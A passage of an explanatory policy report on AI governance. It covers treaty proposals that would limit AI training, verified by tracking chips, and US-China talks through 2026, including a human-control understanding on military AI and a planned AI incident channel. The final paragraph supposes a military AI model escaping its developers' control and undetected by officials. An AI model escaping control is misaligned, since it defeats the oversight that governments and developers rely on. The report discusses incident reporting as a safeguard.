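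Other proposals would cover everyone. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) suggested making a multinational consortium the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, which would rule out national defence projects. They did not address whether governments would agree to this. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2025 that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and verify the limit by tracking chips. Such a limit can apply as easily to military training runs as to commercial ones.

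A treaty that covers only civilian AI is easier to sign, but governments would still worry about each other's secret projects, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that they could keep racing in secret. A treaty that also covers military work would address that worry, but it needs inspection methods that rivals trust, and those methods are the least mature.

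The two leading AI powers have not agreed to either kind of treaty. At their first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned to American export controls, according to Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until then.

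The talks resumed under Trump. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the US and China and a channel for them to warn each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the announcement did not define an incident. She also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An administration with that view is unlikely to propose inspecting data centres.

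Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more practical agenda in a speech on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help a cautious laboratory in either country, and neither side would have to reveal a model to take part.

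Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is the first reported understanding between the two countries on military AI beyond nuclear weapons, but it concerns the use of AI and would not affect how either side trains a model.

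The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

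The incident channel may matter more, because a warning about an escaped model is useful even between governments that distrust each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing those reports on. The domestic rules would have to cover defence work too. If either country exempts its military laboratories, the officials who staff its channel may not learn that a military model has escaped until the other country asks about it.
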